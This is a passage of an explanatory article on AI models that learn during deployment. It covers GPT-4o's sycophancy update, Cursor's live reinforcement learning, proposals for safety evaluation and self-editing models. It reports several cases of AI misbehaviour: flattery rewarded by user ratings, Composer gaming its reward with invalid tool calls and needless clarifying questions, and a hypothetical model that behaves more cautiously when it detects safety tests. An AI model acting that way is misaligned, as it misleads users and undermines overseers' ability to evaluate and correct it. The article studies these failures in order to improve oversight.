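This was offline evolution, even though live feedback shaped it, because OpenAI trained and tested the candidate before releasing it as a fixed version.

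The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals are used to score them, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

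Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on an added signal for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once approval counts for more than a third of the total, even though the main signal is still higher for the candid answer.

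OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

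The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because the measures OpenAI uses in such tests include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had pushed the model to earn. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A rating given soon after a flattering answer doesn't show whether the user later regretted taking its advice.

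OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday and, after seeing problems, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so many people could have used the faulty version before then. The rollback could not undo decisions they had already made on its advice.

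OpenAI then changed its release process. It added tests for sycophancy and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, could now block a release even if the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. These changes should catch the same fault if it recurs, but a fault that nobody has thought to measure could still get through. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations won't catch everything.

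### Cursor's suggestion model

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Cursor's own figures (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

The aim of the training was to stop the model from making suggestions that people would reject. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

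0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises reward makes a suggestion only when it estimates that p is above that threshold. The real reward also accounts for the length of a suggestion and jumps to other places in the code.

The need for frequent releases comes from the method. Let θ be the model's weights, s the state of the user's code, a the model's action, and π(a|s, θ) the probability that the model takes that action. The direction in which to change the weights to increase the average reward J is

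∇J(θ) = average of [∇log π(a|s, θ) × R(s, a)],

where R is the reward. The average has to be over actions chosen by the current model. Once the weights change, the old data describe what a different model did, so Cursor puts the new version in front of users to collect fresh data. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. People therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was that they were interrupted less often. If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

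### A coding agent with a new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes training the agent on live use. Developers train such models mainly in simulated coding environments, but a user is much harder to simulate than a computer. This is another example of the reality gap, which live training avoids by using real people.

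In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, from use of the current version. It turns users' reactions into rewards and uses them to calculate new weights. It then runs the updated model through its test suites and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

In a comparative test with users, edits by the improved Composer 1.5 remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so the two smaller figures are hard to assess.

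Composer also learned ways to earn reward without helping. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, since this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose an edit has a 40% chance of earning 1 point and a 60% chance of losing 1. Its expected reward is −0.2, so asking a question for 0 points scores higher, even if the instructions were clear. Giving zero for doing nothing makes sense for Tab, whose users can keep typing, but someone who asks Composer for an edit wants one. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses containing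 edits was falling, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of cheating more likely but harder to get away with. In a simulation, cheating only raises the score, whereas real users complain when the work isn't done. They add that this holds only if the reward captures what users want. The GPT-4o update did not meet that condition, since users in the test approved of the fault. Programmers may be better judges, since broken code often fails quickly. But code with a hidden security flaw can stay in a project for years and would count as a success by Cursor's measure.

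Composer's training mixes online and offline evolution. Cursor computes and tests each candidate version away from users, but the next version learns from trials that users supply. The table compares the products.

| Product | From use to change | Known checks before release | Reported fault and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Hours | None for each change | Offensive posts; withdrawn within about two days |
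| GPT-4o | Probably weeks or months | Test suites, expert testing, A/B test | Sycophancy; full rollback began after four days |
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Not described | None reported |
| Cursor Composer | About 5 hours | Test suites | Broken requests and needless questions; reward changed |

A shorter cycle lets a company repair a fault sooner but leaves less time to notice it before the next release. OpenAI needed about two days of monitoring to recognise the problem with GPT-4o. In that time, Cursor could release nine more versions of Composer, each trained partly on users' reactions to a faulty version, so restoring the previous version would achieve little.

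Live training has not replaced larger offline updates at Cursor either. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes that later version's improvements to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

### Do safety evaluations break?

Jain calls Cursor's approach unusual, because most other providers release a new model only every few months. The largest laboratories do not seem to have fully explained in print why they keep weights frozen between releases, so some of the reasons must be inferred. Gabe Goodhart of IBM gives reliability as one reason in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, saying that "modern AI relies on static weights to build trust", because people expect what worked yesterday to work today.

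Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes the argument in its strongest form. It imagines CodeBot, a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps updating its weights in use. Over six months, three things might happen:

- CodeBot learns from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss software vulnerabilities, and it becomes better at attacking systems.
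- Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so CodeBot refuses less often.
- CodeBot comes to recognise the style of safety tests and behaves more cautiously during them than in ordinary use.

In each case, the original report describes a version of the model that no longer exists. Continuous testing may not solve this, because a model that learns from all its inputs could also learn from the tests.

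These scenarios are hypothetical, and according to the article, continual learning has not arrived at scale for the most advanced models and may be fairly distant. The loss of refusals is the most believable scenario because similar things have already happened. User approval helped make GPT-4o too agreeable, and agents that stored lessons from harmless tasks carried out harmful requests more often. The scenario in which a model learns to behave well during tests depends less on learning in use, since a model could pick up this habit in training and keep it with frozen weights.

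The GPT-4o case also shows that freezing a model does not prevent this kind of drift, since user feedback can push a model in a bad direction between releases as well as during use. Freezing does give the company a fixed version to test and an earlier one to restore. "Break" is also too strong a word for what happens to tests of limits that CodeBot can't change, such as a block on network access.

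The article proposes limits on how far a model may move from its tested version before it is automatically retested. It also suggests logs of what the model has learned, separate components for safety behaviour and for learning, and continuous certification. Setting a limit on drift requires knowing how a change in weights affects behaviour, and Scrivens could only estimate that relationship for a language model. Another proposal is to check after each batch of updates whether the parts of the network that produce refusals are still intact. This could be faster than testing thousands of requests, but according to the article, the tools do not exist yet.

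### Other reasons to freeze the weights

Catastrophic forgetting has the best experimental support. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first saw it in small models over 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that larger language models may forget more.

One partial remedy is to mix old material into the new. Another, DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation from 2017, makes important weights harder to change. It trains the network to minimise

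loss on the new material + (λ/2) × the sum of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. If λ is 1, moving a weight by 0.5 costs 1.25 when F is 10 but only 0.0125 when F is 0.1. The method protects only what F measures. If developers calculate F from mathematics problems, the weights behind the model's refusals may get no protection. Safety training is in the same network as everything else, so a model could forget it too.

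Tay illustrates the risk of deliberate poisoning. Transformer says that if a model updated every time it received feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist. A large user base offers limited protection, because attackers can focus on a subject that few other users rate. Ten thousand people are only 0.002% of 500 million users, but if ordinary users rate just 20,000 answers about a small company in a week, ten thousand organised users who each rate one such answer would supply a third of that week's ratings on the company.

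Privacy is probably another reason, though this is an inference. Language models can sometimes reproduce text from their training data. If two rival law firms shared a model that learned from both, one firm might receive details of the other's clients. A company can delete a stored document, but it may not be able to reliably remove private information from a model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to do this reliably for harmful patterns.

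Giving every customer a separate copy of the model would reduce the risk of leaks, but storing the copies would be expensive. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a million copies would need 54 petabytes. Low-rank adaptation needs much less storage because it keeps the main model frozen and adds a small set of trainable weights for each customer. Transformer says each set takes no more memory than a short phone video. At 100 megabytes each, a million sets would need 0.1 petabytes. However, Transformer also says that these added weights can't handle large changes in skill. Each customer's version could also behave differently and would need its own tests.

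It is also unclear who would be liable for harm, which may be another reason for hospitals to prefer locked software. A faulty answer could come from the original training, what the model learned in use, or both. A 2026 opinion column in Mint, by a partner at the law firm Trilegal, proposes treating a learning model like an electricity supply, where the power company is responsible up to the meter and the household for the wiring beyond it. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning, and whoever lets the model learn would be strictly liable for the rest. But unlike electricity, a learning model changes depending on who uses it. If a hospital's model lost its safeguards after six months of learning, the hospital would blame the developer's safeguards and the developer would blame the hospital's data.

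### The case for letting models learn

Freezing a model also has drawbacks. An assistant trained in January doesn't know about a software library released in March unless someone supplies the information, and it may repeat a mistake that users have corrected many times. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue in a March 2026 paper that today's models perform unpredictably outside the conditions of their training and rely on teams of people to collect data and retrain them. In their proposal, as summarised in the Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, an agent would learn throughout its life by observing and acting, while a controller decided what it should learn from and when. Developers would evolve the controller offline over millions of simulated lifetimes, then keep it fixed during the agent's life. The agent would therefore learn online under an update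 rule that people could examine in advance, but simulating so many lifetimes would take enormous computing power.

Researchers disagree about how much continual learning matters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. Searchable document stores and larger context windows, which let a model read more text at once, already solve part of the problem.

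### A model that writes its own training notes

SEAL, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is one of the best-known attempts to let a language model direct its own learning. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes how the model writes a "self-edit", for example a set of notes about a passage it has just read. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that a self-edit can contain only training data D and settings H, such as how fast to learn. A fixed procedure U then produces the new weights:

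new weights = U(old weights, D, H).

The researchers test the updated model, and train the model on the self-edits that worked so that it writes better ones. Mint reports that a model with one billion parameters went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to over 70%. In another test, a larger model learned more from its own notes than from notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model at the time.

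But SEAL's performance on earlier tasks gradually declined as the researchers applied a series of self-edits. They had included nothing to prevent this forgetting, so a better method might reduce it. Judging a self-edit also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training and testing a model each time. In everyday use, someone would have to supply the test questions too, though the researchers suggest that the model might write them.

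In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model with 27 billion parameters examines its failures on practice problems and, instead of following a fixed training procedure, writes code that changes its weights directly. In the main experiment, a separate program tests the edit once on reserved problems, and the model then decides whether to submit it. The best edit improved accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%.

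The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions, and two of the other three produced statistically significant improvements. Fan and colleagues stress that accuracy only rose over the eight sessions, but each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. The improved model also ran out of space less often. In one example, the original model repeated a sentence 549 times without answering. Part of the gain therefore came from getting stuck less often, which is useful but different from learning new mathematics.

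Smaller models in the same family fared worse. The nine-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, even though its own tests had not supported the edit. A model can therefore be able to change itself before it has the judgement to reject a bad change. The reserved test in the main experiment reduces this risk for mathematics, but it would not show whether an edit had affected the model's refusals.

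### What companies were selling by late 2026

As of November 2026, no widely released general-purpose model seems to update its own weights while in use. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. Google's Titans, a research design, comes close to one by keeping the main model frozen and adding a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens. Google's later Nested Learning method lets different parts of a network change at different speeds, but Goodhart says its results do not resolve forgetting.

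Commercial products still personalise mostly through stored text. For example, ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Anthropic's Claude Code takes notes on users' preferences and feedback (Hornstein, *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*).

The start-up Engram (2026) trains a compact memory for each customer and is testing its models with Microsoft. It claims that its models match or outperform the most advanced models while using up to 100 times fewer tokens. Trajectory, another start-up, retrains openly available models on user feedback for companies such as Harvey, which makes legal software. One of Trajectory's founders says that involving people makes this approach safer than fully autonomous self-improvement, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*.

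Products sold as continuous learning often include an update gate. Datawizz (2026) tests updates against real usage patterns before releasing them in stages, and describes "continuous" as "configurable, not always-on". Noeri, which raised $110 million about five months after its founding, plans systems that correct their own instructions and retrain some of their models while they run. But the business news site Inc. Russia reports that these systems are meant to explain each proposed improvement and send it to the customer's specialists for approval. Noeri has not yet published independent comparisons, so it is too early to say how well the approach works or how many proposals a specialist could check in a day.
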